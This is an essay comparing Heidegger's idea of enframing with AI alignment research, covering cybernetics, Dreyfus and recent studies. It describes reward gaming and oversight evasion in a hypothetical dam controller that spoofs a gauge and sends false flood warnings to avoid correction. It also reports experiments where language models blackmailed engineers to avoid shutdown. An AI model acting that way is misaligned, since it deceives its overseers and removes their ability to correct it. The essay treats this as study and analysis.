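# Does Heidegger's idea of enframing describe the danger of AI better than alignment does?

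## Enframing and misalignment as two accounts of danger

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) thought that in an age of modern technology, things appear to people as resources ready for use. He called this way of appearing enframing (*Gestell*) and considered it more dangerous than any machine. Alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers, their users or humanity intend or value. Alignment researchers think the danger of AI comes from capable systems that pursue something else.

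Both accounts have links to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication through feedback in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. In 1960 he warned that anyone who gives a fast machine a purpose had better be sure it is the purpose they really want, which remains a concise statement of the alignment problem. Heidegger came to regard cybernetics as the successor to philosophy.

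### Heidegger's argument about technology

Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology*, which began as a 1953 lecture, starts from two statements that hardly anyone would dispute, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. Together they make up the instrumental definition. Heidegger grants that this definition is correct, for a power station as much as for a sawmill. But he argues that a correct statement can identify a real feature of a thing and still miss its essence, what the thing fundamentally is. The essence of a tree is not itself a tree, and in the same way the essence of technology is not itself technological, so nobody will find it by inspecting machines.

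The instrumental definition also leads people to try to master technology, because if technology is a means, everything depends on using it well. Heidegger observes that the will to master it grows more urgent as technology threatens to slip out of human control. He questions whether technology is only a means.

To work out what a means is, Heidegger goes back to Aristotle's four causes, using a silver chalice as his example. The chalice depends on the silver, on the shape that makes it a chalice, on the sacrificial rite that determines in advance what sort of vessel it has to be, and on the silversmith. Later philosophy treated the silversmith as the primary cause, the one who produces an effect. Heidegger reads the Greek word for cause, *aition*, as that to which something else is indebted. On this reading, the silversmith considers the other three causes and brings them together so that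 the chalice can appear. The Greeks called this *poiesis*, or bringing-forth, a term that covers a blossom opening by itself as well as the work of a craftsman.

Bringing-forth moves something out of concealment into the open. Heidegger calls this revealing, and the rest of his argument depends on it. Revealing is the way things show up as meaningful to people at all, before anyone judges or uses them. A shipbuilder has the finished ship in view before starting work, and selects and cuts the timber accordingly, so making depends on a prior way of seeing. Heidegger relies heavily on the histories of Greek words, which are weak support for a claim about what making is. The shipbuilder example, which doesn't depend on etymology, is better support.

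For Heidegger, modern technology is also a way of revealing, but it demands that nature supply energy that people can extract and store. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing. In a coalfield, the ground shows up as a deposit, and miners stockpile the coal so that its heat is available on demand. Farming has changed in a similar way. The peasant Heidegger describes entrusted the seed to the forces of growth and watched over it, whereas agriculture is now the mechanised food industry.

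Heidegger's best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The old wooden bridge that had joined the banks for hundreds of years was built to fit the river. The plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure, so what the river is now depends on what the power station is. He contrasts the Rhine that drives the turbines with "The Rhine" of Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn. He expects the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answers that perhaps it is, but only as something the holiday industry keeps on call for tour groups.

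Heidegger uses "standing-reserve" (*Bestand*) for things that people hold ready for use. The river and coal have become standing-reserve, and so has an airliner on the runway. The airliner is also an object, but as it waits there it is standing-reserve because it guarantees that transport is possible, with every part ready for use. William Lovitt, the translator of Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, notes that the term emphasizes how readily such things can be called up on demand and replaced, rather than how long they last. It covers things as different as uranium and illustrated magazines, and critics object that it hides real differences between technologies.

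The same description applies to people. Heidegger cites talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's "supply of patients". A forester who measures felled timber may walk the same path as his grandfather, but he now works to the orders of the timber industry, whether he knows it or not. The industry supplies cellulose to meet the demand for paper, which goes to newspapers and magazines. These lead the public to accept what they print, so that a set pattern of opinion is available on demand. Even so, people never become mere standing-reserve, because they do the ordering.

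Enframing is Heidegger's name for this whole way of revealing. In ordinary German a *Gestell* is a rack or frame, such as a bookrack, and Heidegger admits that his use of the word is strange. His grammar can also mislead, because he writes that enframing "challenges" people and "drives out" other possibilities, though no agent is doing either. The engineer and the forester already deal with the world as stock, much as a child is born into a language. Nobody decided on enframing, but Heidegger also denies that it happens beyond all human doing. The turbine and the engineer in the drafting room both have a place within it, but machines are not instances of enframing in the way that oaks are instances of trees.

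Heidegger also denies that enframing began with machines. Well before power machinery, seventeenth-century physicists treated nature as a system of forces they could calculate in advance, and Heidegger calls their physics the herald of enframing. He adds that modern physicists may give up the hope of picturing nature but will never give up the requirement that it remain "orderable as a system of information".

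What Heidegger calls the danger follows from this, and it is separate from particular dangers such as bombs. He describes two signs of it. People who deal with everything as stock come close to having to take themselves as stock. They also pose as lords of the earth, and since everything they meet looks like their own construction, they seem to meet only themselves. Both signs have a loss behind them. Where ordering prevails, other ways of revealing fall away, above all bringing-forth, and people eventually take ordering for how things simply are, unable to tell that it is a way of revealing. Heidegger holds that this threat has already reached human beings in their essence, whatever the machines may do, and elsewhere he ranks it above nuclear war.

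Heidegger opens the last part of the essay with two lines by Hölderlin, which say that the saving power also grows where danger is. He argues that if enframing is a way of revealing, then whoever recognises it as one also recognises that revealing needs human beings, and that they have a share in it which they did not invent. Enframing is therefore not a fate that forces people either to push on blindly with technology or to curse it. But he holds that human activity can never directly counter the danger, and that people can only reflect on it and keep it in view. He places some hope in art, which is akin to technology yet fundamentally different from it, and which the Greeks also called *techne*, the root of the word "technology". He says that no one can tell whether art can fulfil this hope.

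Heidegger gave more practical advice in a 1955 speech in his home town of Messkirch. He contrasted calculative thinking, which is planning, researching and weighing up prospects, with meditative thinking, which is reflecting on what it all means, and called both justified and necessary. He recommended an attitude of releasement (*Gelassenheit*), which means using technical devices because they are unavoidable, but refusing to let them define what matters.

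### Cybernetics and the "electronic brain"

Heidegger said little about computers, and his few remarks have more to do with logic, science and language than with the machines. The earliest comes near the end of *What Is Called Thinking?*, a lecture course of 1951 and 1952, where he traces how the Greek *logos* narrowed into logic, the theory of judgment. He says that Western logic finally becomes logistics (an older name for symbolic logic), whose development has produced the "electronic brain". Through this machine, he adds, human nature comes to fit the way of being that appears in technology, which is the reverse of saying that the machine is coming to resemble a human being. He does not address there whether the machine thinks, a question that the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later took up, drawing on Heidegger's work.

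Heidegger gave a fuller statement in 1964 in "The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking", available in English in *On Time and Being* (1977). The "end" in the title means completion, the place where the whole history of philosophy gathers into its most extreme possibility. Since the Greeks, philosophy has given rise to separate sciences, and these now do its work. Heidegger says they will be united by a new fundamental science, cybernetics, the theory of how to steer the planning and organisation of human labour (*GA14*, the fourteenth volume of his collected works). Under its influence, language becomes an exchange of news, and the arts become instruments of information. Scientists equate truth with efficiency and judge a hypothesis true by what it achieves in the progress of research. The need to ask about technology presumably dies out to the extent that technology shapes how the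 world appears.

Heidegger's talk of October 1965, translated as *On the Question Concerning the Determination of the Matter for Thinking* (2010), connects these claims to the technology essay. The leading ideas of cybernetics are information, steering and feedback. Its practitioners can apply them to everything only because things have already dissolved into standing-reserves, which people can make, deliver and replace at any time. Cybernetics is therefore a symptom of this change rather than its source. Human freedom is a problem for cybernetics. Heidegger says that in cybernetics the human being is, for now, "a disturbing factor" in the calculation, and that the prospective solution is to define freedom itself as something planned and therefore steerable.

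The most often quoted remarks come from an interview Heidegger gave to *Der Spiegel* in September 1966, on the understanding that it would appear only after his death. It was published in May 1976. When the interviewers asked what now takes the place of philosophy, he answered, "Cybernetics." He also said that human beings do not master technology, in its essence, by their own power, and that only a god can still save us.

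Heidegger's claims are about the present and are not forecasts about AI. In the 1965 talk he says that we do not know the future, and that insight into the present is enough for his purpose. His one real prediction, that cybernetics would soon guide the sciences, was half right. Cybernetics faded as a named discipline within a couple of decades, but feedback and information became everyday terms in biology, economics, engineering and the study of machine learning. His claim about mastery is that people cannot master the way in which everything shows up for them. This does not mean that machines will disobey, so a perfectly obedient computer would not be a counterexample.

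### The alignment account

Alignment researchers use "losing control" more literally. A capable system chooses the actions that best achieve some goal. That goal can differ from the one its makers intended, either because they specified it badly or because training produced another goal that happened to fit the training cases. For almost any goal, a capable system has reason to gather resources and to keep people from stopping or altering it.

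Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave this reasoning its standard form in a 2012 paper and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an intelligent system need not have good final goals, and that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated the second point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want, so that they have a reason to let people switch them off.

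Suppose engineers let a learning system control the gates of Heidegger's dam and score it by the day's revenue, in thousands of euros. They want to make money while keeping the river flowing, but the score counts only the money. After the first bad result, they add a penalty of 40 for any night when a downstream gauge reads low.

| Plan | River below the dam | Score, revenue only | Score with penalty |
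|---|---|---|---|
| Release water steadily | Flows day and night | 100 | 100 |
| Hold water at night, release it when prices peak | Dry every night | 120 | 80 |
| The same, but keep the pool around the gauge full | Dry every night except at the gauge | 118 | 118 |

If the system is scored on revenue alone, it picks the second plan, and the fish die. The penalty lowers that plan's score to 80, so the system switches to the third, which meets the requirement at the gauge but leaves the rest of the bed as dry as before. If there is an even chance that an inspector sees the dry bed and returns the gates to steady release for the day, the third plan is worth ½ × 118 + ½ × 100 = 109. If the system can keep the inspector away with a false flood warning that lowers its score by 1, it scores 117. Avoiding correction therefore raises the score, even though the score has no term for inspectors or for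 staying in charge of the gates. The argument concerns capable systems because a weak one would never find the third plan, let alone the flood warning.

The example assumes a system that maximises a single number. Today's leading AI systems are built around language models, which first learn to continue text and are then trained further towards the behaviour their developers want. Nobody writes their goals down as a formula, so researchers have to test whether they behave like the dam controller. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, starts from the company's earlier experiments. In those experiments, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down.

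Their explanation only partly matches Bostrom's reasoning. The safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat, without the tools that let a model act for itself. Kutasov and colleagues think that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned from its training texts, including science fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. On this view, the blackmail came more from following a familiar plot than from reasoning about shutdown.

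They first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists a very similar temptation. Misconduct across three staged tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind, with about 85 million tokens (the word fragments in which such models process text), brought it to about 1%. A quite different set, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, did as well with 3 million tokens. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer in light of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, and without this step the rate was 19%.

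Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave admirably. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material demonstrated how to act in the tests.

Alignment in this form does more than restrain a model. The training that came closest to drilling a prohibition did worst. Training that gave the model reasons and a picture of its own character worked better, and the model could draw on these to act well in cases nobody had listed. How widely this holds is less certain. The results come from staged tests that a developer ran on its own models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included staged temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model taught from documents may memorise the constitution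 and recite it without internalising it.

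## Is enframing the deeper danger?

Heidegger never wrote about alignment, so anyone who wants to set enframing against it has to build the argument from his claims. It runs as follows:

1. How things show up to people limits what they can want.
2. Under enframing, things show up as resources.
3. Alignment fits machines to wants that people already have, and treats values as targets.
4. A perfectly aligned AI would therefore entrench enframing.
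5. Losing the capacity for other ways of revealing is a greater danger than physical destruction.

If all these claims are true, successful alignment would make the greater danger worse. Heidegger makes the first two claims and the last. The American philosopher Iain Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology’s Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), comes closest to making the other two, although he writes about AI in general and says little about alignment research.

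### What people can want

The first claim is hard to deny in a weak form. People want things under some description, and they get their descriptions from the practices around them, which is why nobody in medieval Europe wanted a better credit score. A child who grows up where everyone speaks of the river as megawatts and hotel bookings can want more of either, or a fairer division of both, but she would struggle to want what Hölderlin's hymn praises. The strong form, that no one can want anything the prevailing way of revealing leaves out, is false, because people in industrial countries go on pilgrimages and campaign to remove dams. Heidegger can't hold it either, because he thinks people can recognise enframing for what it is.

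The second claim is true by definition, but how far enframing prevails remains an open question. Thomson describes two stages. From Descartes onwards, modern people saw themselves as subjects facing a world of objects to master. Later they began to treat themselves the same way, so that both subject and object became material to improve. Thomson, following Heidegger, finds the basis of this second stage in Nietzsche's picture of reality as forces struggling against each other, with no purpose beyond continuing the struggle. Nothing in such a reality has a meaning of its own, and all that remains is the drive to get the most for the least, which Thomson calls the optimization imperative.

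Thomson's example is AI-enabled cheating at school. If students think of education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, cheating is "perfectly rational". This explains a good deal about education, but his claim is about a whole age.

### Values as targets

Thomson objects to a line in *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, which urges people to shape the future with their values. He thinks the idea that people can control the future by imposing values on it is a large part of the problem. It assumes that the world has no value until subjects assign it some, so values become one more thing to specify and deliver. One common way of training language models fits this description rather well. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model on the comparisons. The raters' sense of what is good becomes a data set, which is close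 to what Heidegger means by standing-reserve.

Alignment researchers can reply that some of them design machines that don't take any current statement of human values as final. The clearest case is Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want. Suppose the controller of the dam considers a new schedule that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the town. If it acts at once, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2. If it asks first, and the town blocks the schedule when it is bad, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The controller therefore has a reason to leave the decision with the town.

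But the 10 and the −6 are set before the controller asks, and they stay fixed while it revises its estimate of what the river is worth to the town. Real people change their minds about what matters, and the machines they live with influence those changes. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for altering what people want. A controller could score very well, for example, by spending ten years teaching the town to like dry riverbeds. They also compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and found that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

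So the third claim is wrong about alignment as a field, because alignment researchers have recognized the difficulty and stated it more exactly than Heidegger's followers have. The claim also does not fit the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, in which models behaved better when their training gave them reasons. But it fairly describes much ordinary practice, and it points to a problem that nobody has solved.

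The fourth claim concerns what happens if alignment succeeds anyway. Thomson imagines readers who order stories from a machine, in the style of their favourite authors and with themselves as the hero. The stories might be only 70 percent as good as the authors' own, but they would arrive at once and could be varied endlessly. These readers would get exactly what they want, but they would no longer come across books they would never have chosen, which might have changed what they want. Thomson fears that we would merely "impose and refine our preexisting tastes".

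Thomson calls a related difficulty the problem of the happy enframer, someone who is content, feels that nothing is missing, and thinks the cure for technology's troubles is more efficient technology. Surveys and user ratings would not detect a loss in such a life. Thomson can't explain what is wrong with it by appealing to what the happy enframer wants. He has to say that a life of responding to things that exceed one's present understanding is better, whether or not the person living it agrees. Many philosophers with no interest in Heidegger would say the same. The dispute is over whether a good life consists in getting what one wants, and alignment researchers don't have to take either side.

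The fourth claim also depends on people's wants having already narrowed. Many people want to be challenged, and pay strict teachers to do it. An AI aligned with someone like this would recommend a difficult book. Thomson allows for this, and counts even ChatGPT among the devices that can help people bring out something meaningful. Aligned AI would entrench enframing in a society where people no longer wanted anything else, or in one where they regularly chose what was easy over what they wanted on reflection, which is common enough to take seriously.

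### The hydrogen bomb

Heidegger states the last claim best in his 1955 memorial address at Messkirch. The American chemist Wendell Stanley had recently predicted that chemists would soon be able to change living substance at will. Heidegger said that, compared with this technological attack on human life and human nature, the explosion of the hydrogen bomb "means little". He expected an uncanny change precisely if the bombs did not explode. He also said that a "far greater danger" would threaten once the danger of a third world war had gone. People might come to accept and practise calculative thinking as the only kind, and so throw away their nature as beings who reflect.

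Heidegger also predicted that engineers would learn to control atomic energy. His fear is therefore about what happens when people do control a technology, which is why the passage applies so easily to aligned AI.

Heidegger was somewhat unfair to the scientists he quoted. As evidence that nobody was reflecting, he cited a statement by eighteen Nobel laureates that science is a road to a happier life. The statement comes from the Mainau Declaration, a warning against nuclear weapons, which immediately goes on to express horror that science is giving humanity the means to destroy itself.

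In Thomson's reconstruction, the greatest danger is that enframing could become permanent. Each earlier understanding of what things are eventually gave way to another. Enframing might not, because people who see the world this way dismiss every alternative in advance as useless or unquantifiable. They would forget their capacity to disclose the world in new ways, and then forget that they had forgotten it. Thomson adds that genetic engineering might make this change part of human biology, deliberately or by accident.

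An obvious objection is that extinction would be worse than enframing by Heidegger's own measure. He holds that revealing needs human beings, so if everyone dies, every way of revealing ends, including those that permanent enframing would block. Extinction would also leave nobody to recover, whereas Heidegger thinks that with enframing, the saving power grows where the danger is.

Heidegger's defenders can reply that by "danger" he means a threat to what human beings are, not expected harm. People who die in a war die as beings who could still reflect, and enframing threatens that ability. Even someone who measured danger by expected harm could rank enframing first. Suppose that permanent enframing is a fifth as bad as extinction, and that its probability is 50%, against 5% for extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 from enframing and 1 × 0.05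 = 0.05 from extinction. Heidegger would reject this calculation because it treats the human future as a quantity to manage.

The reply is coherent, but if the two dangers have no common scale, a government or a laboratory can't use "far greater" to decide which to deal with first. Thomson sees the difficulty and grants that particular technological problems, which he compares to symptoms, might kill the patient before anyone understands the disease. He therefore wants people to work on both, and says that Heidegger underplays the need. His priorities also depend partly on his judgement that superintelligent AI is "nowhere in the offing", which was easier to defend in early 2025 than it would be now.

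The objection does not rule out a more modest reading, on which people could avoid destruction and still lose something very important without noticing. If so, alignment would be insufficient, but no less urgent.

### How much can analytic terms absorb?

Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk already covers more than extinction, since it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. He lists as one form a civilisation that reaches its full technical powers but is hopelessly flawed, and a galaxy full of happy beings who treat everything as a resource could well qualify. Bostrom adds that people may not yet know what to aim for, and should therefore protect their ability to recognise value and act on it. This is very close to Thomson's worry about a permanent loss of alternatives.

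*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, comes closer to Heidegger on how the loss might happen. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their influence, even if no machine seizes power. Each change makes the next easier, as when firms that profit from automation lobby for laws that favour it. Like enframing, this process happens without anyone deciding on it. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with human influence over outcomes, and people who kept all their influence could still turn everything into stock.

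These terms leave out how people come to have standards at all, and whether they can still encounter anything that changes those standards. Heidegger asks about both, whereas Bostrom asks how well the future would go by the right standard, even if nobody knows it yet. A Heideggerian might also object that "potential" already describes the future as a reserve to keep available. That objection is too broad, since it would apply to any statement of what people should protect, including Heidegger's own call to keep meditative thinking alive.

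A recent dispute in mathematics shows the difference. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but complained that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. This is an alignment argument with the same structure as the example of the gauge below the dam. The concern extended beyond prizewinners. The International Mathematical Union had endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June, and Universiteit Leiden's (2026) account of the declaration describes mathematics as rooted in human understanding.

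Tao has also said things that sound closer to Heidegger. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports a July talk in which he asked his audience to assume that AI will soon perform a reasonable share of mathematical tasks. Under that assumption, mathematicians have to think about their goals and values. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Tao as writing that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it, so mathematicians have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

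This matches Heidegger's example of the coalfield, except that the resource is questions instead of coal. Yet Tao's protest also treats the problems as a scarce stock that needs conserving. People can evidently resist the ordering of everything as a resource while still talking in its terms, and they may have few other terms available.

If the companies responded to the complaint by training their systems to produce understanding, they would need a way to measure it, such as how well mathematicians answer questions after reading a proof. Explanations would probably improve, but the test score would be another proxy. An alignment researcher would keep improving the measure. A Heideggerian would say that understanding is something mathematicians do, often by finding that the question has changed, and that nobody can deliver it as a product. Both have a point. The medallists noticed the loss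 and described it in public, so enframing has not yet driven out every other way of seeing mathematics.

### Four cases

If enframing is deeper in the sense that it includes misalignment, then misalignment should never occur without enframing. We can test this with the example of the dam. In this example, a society counts as free if its people have the attitude of releasement.

| Case | What happens on the river | Misalignment | Enframing |
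|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, enframed society | The controller earns what the town asks and keeps the river pretty for tour groups. Nobody can think of anything else to ask for. | No | Yes |
| Misaligned AI, enframed society | The controller dries out the river and sends false flood warnings. The town complains about lost bookings. | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned AI, free society | The town sells power but has the gates opened for spawning fish and for a yearly festival. The controller complies. | No | No |
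| Misaligned AI, free society | The controller dries out the river. The town mourns it and can't get it back. | Yes | No |

Neither danger includes the other, because each occurs alone in one of the cases. Heidegger's idea of releasement is that people can use devices and still keep their own sense of what matters. He therefore has to allow that an aligned AI could exist in a free society, though a Heideggerian might object that it never could.

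Enframing may well explain why anyone builds a controller that counts only money, and so be the deeper cause in that case. But people could give a powerful servant the wrong instruction long before they saw rivers as power supplies. Thomson himself traces the fear of disobedient tools to Lucian's second-century story of a sorcerer's apprentice who brings his tools to life and then can't undo the spell.

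In a worse version of the last case, a misaligned system kills everyone, and no society is left to be free. Misalignment can therefore end every way of revealing, whereas enframing leaves people alive who might still recover one.

### Changed vulnerability

In *Human Being @ Risk* (2013), the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that risk lies in the relation between people and the world, and is neither a property of objects alone nor merely a matter of perception. In his view, human beings are always vulnerable, and a technology that protects them in one respect exposes them in another. He uses this argument against transhumanists, who hope to eliminate human weakness through technology, because even a mind running on a computer would depend on the hardware and on whoever maintains it.

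On this view, a list of the threats that an automated dam adds would miss most of the change. The town used to depend on a tired operator but now depends on software and the company that updates it, and perhaps nobody remembers how to work the gates by hand. Studying such changes in what people depend on lets us investigate Heidegger's broad claim one technology at a time.

In *AI Ethics* (2020), Coeckelbergh discusses superintelligence alongside Frankenstein and religious visions of apocalypse. He objects that distant-future scenarios distract people from the risks of systems already in use. His relational account is less help with extinction itself, because someone has to survive to live with a transformed vulnerability.

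Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) similarly recommend that researchers focus less on the worst conceivable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024. They found a fragmented debate full of bold and often unsupported claims, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Many papers described AI in human terms, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar inner state. Few covered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

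This is a useful criticism of those papers, but it does much less to weaken the argument about the dam controller, which has no consciousness, no fear of death and no wish to rule. The method also limits what the review can show. Bareis and colleagues included only English-language papers in indexed publications, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their search terms, which included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", would miss technical work on alignment that avoids such words. The search also predates recent experiments, such as those by Kutasov and colleagues, that provide some of the evidence the reviewers found lacking.

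### What to do

Heidegger offers little practical advice beyond releasement. In the memorial address he says that no commission of statesmen, scientists or technicians can brake or direct the course of the atomic age, and when *Der Spiegel* later pressed him for help, he said he could not give any. Such efforts have been more successful than he expected. Thomson credits generations of informed activists with building a broad political consensus against the use of nuclear weapons, even though governments continue to develop them.

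Thomson's own suggestions are more concrete. Teachers should help students develop their particular abilities and not just their earning power, and readers should look for great books outside their existing tastes. These proposals are sensible, but it is hard to say what result would show that they had failed. Alignment researchers, by contrast, can test a model in situations that tempt it to misbehave, count how often it does, change the training and count again. Legislators can require developers to run such tests before releasing a model.

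Before running a test of this kind, somebody has to decide what counts as good behaviour. In the town by the dam, the engineers could use alignment research to find out whether the controller will open the gates on the day of the festival, but that research would not give the townspeople a reason to hold a festival.

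## Can machines think, and does the danger depend on it?

Several philosophers influenced by Heidegger hold that computers can't think. This can mean that there are things a computer will never manage to do, or that whatever it does will not amount to thinking. Only the first claim, if true, would make computers less dangerous and give alignment researchers less to worry about.

### Rules and relevance

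Hubert Dreyfus taught a course on Heidegger at MIT in the 1960s, while researchers in its AI laboratory were trying to build intelligence out of facts and rules. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) argued that skilled people do not work from facts and rules. A chess master sees promising and threatening areas on the board before working through possible moves. Applying a rule also requires someone to recognise that it covers the case at hand, and if that takes a further rule, the regress never ends.

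Dreyfus's example is a knife, which means different things at dinner, in an operating theatre and in a fight. A program could look for clues, such as plates, but what the plates mean also depends on the situation, so the program needs a wider context to interpret them, and a still wider one to interpret that. People avoid this regress because they are always in some situation already. Someone who goes into the kitchen to make dinner doesn't work out that it is a kitchen. Dreyfus attributes this to people's bodies and needs, which make some things matter to them before they start reasoning.

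In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) connected the difficulty with the frame problem. When something in the world changes, a program that stores facts about the world has to determine which of them still hold. A teacher who writes "open windows" on the blackboard doesn't need to think about whether the windows stay shut, but a program that works on explicit facts has to store or infer that they do. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer who spelled out the effect of each action on each fact would need 100,000 statements, nearly all of them recording no change.

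Logicians shortened the list by letting the program assume that a fact still holds unless some action is known to change it. But this assumption doesn't determine which changes matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner could also decide the race. A good judge of horses sees that such a fact is relevant on hearing it, but nobody could list all such facts in advance, because almost anything might matter.

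By 2007 some researchers had tried to build machines closer to Heidegger's account. Rodney Brooks at MIT made robots that consulted their sensors instead of an internal model of the world. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but said that the robots, like ants, responded only to a few fixed features and so never faced the problem of deciding what is relevant. He had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who found that when a rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns of brain activity for all the other smells change too. Past experience then changes how things strike the animal, so it doesn't need to search a list. Freeman contrasted this with computer memory, where adding new items doesn't change the old ones. Artificial neural networks are more like his rabbits' brains, since training on one example changes numbers that the network uses for many others.

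Dreyfus still thought that a program of this kind would need a detailed model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains, and that nobody had a chance of building one. He also scorned claims about progress. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had named the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success is a step towards the final goal. Dreyfus's brother compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon. In 2012 Dreyfus argued that people commit this fallacy when they predict the singularity, when self-improving machines are supposed to leave human intelligence far behind. This is a fair warning that there may be an unnoticed obstacle, but Dreyfus needed his argument about bodies and relevance to show that there is one.

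### The evidence since Dreyfus

In 1972 Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four kinds and said how far computers could go with each.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict in 1972 | What computers do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Looking up words one by one | Programmable | Routine |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, elementary logic | Programmable | Routine |
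| Complex formal | Chess, theorems with no mechanical method of proof | Possible in principle, partly in practice | Beat every grandmaster, prove major theorems |
| Nonformal | Riddles, translating ordinary language in context | Impossible for a program to reproduce directly | Translate and converse fluently |

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and Dreyfus emphasized the prediction's failure. It arguably came true in 1996, about three decades late, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra. It came true beyond dispute in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic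 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Dreyfus never said such a proof was impossible in principle. Ordinary language is a more serious problem for his view, because he held that no program could handle it as adults do. Today's language models mostly use a method called attention. For each word, the model scores how strongly every other word bears on it, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of word *i* is e^(*sᵢ*) divided by the sum of e^(*sⱼ*) over all the words, where *s* is the score.

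In "The surgeon asked for the knife", a model processing "knife" might give "surgeon" a score of 3, "asked" 1 and "for" 0. If we ignore the other words, these scores become weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so "surgeon" has the most influence on which kind of knife the word represents. The scores come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's text predictions, not from a rule someone wrote about surgeons. The words also affect one another at the same time, so the model doesn't have to identify the context first. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, a Heideggerian study of machine learning, concedes that attention appears to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified.

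Dreyfus's defenders can say that he was attacking a different kind of program. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, distinguishes programs that manipulate symbols from networks modelled on the brain. Thomson credits Dreyfus with helping to inspire the newer approach, and treats its success as support for him. That is fair in part, because the failure of handwritten rules and the success of trained networks both fit Dreyfus's view of skill. But the networks' success doesn't support his claim that a machine needs a body like ours. A language model has no such body and still picks out what is relevant in a sentence, probably because people with bodies wrote the texts it learned from.

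Physical skill is a better test of that claim. Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), in which a real humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Dreyfus would probably have called the production line a micro-world, the early AI programmers' term for an artificial setting where they decided beforehand which few things could matter. He could hardly say the same of the language models, because nobody built them to control robots.

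Failures of relevance still happen. Thomson describes a robotaxi in San Francisco that reportedly dragged a screaming pedestrian twenty feet in 2023 because its procedure after an accident was to pull over to the kerb. Most human drivers would have stayed where they were. Dreyfus described this kind of failure well, but he did not prove that engineers can't overcome it.

### Thinking and goosebumps

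The philosopher Byung-Chul Han has a different reason for denying that AI can think. In *the idiots revolution*, Han (2023) says that the world grips and affects thinkers before they capture it in concepts. "The first thought image is goosebumps", he writes, and AI can't get goosebumps.

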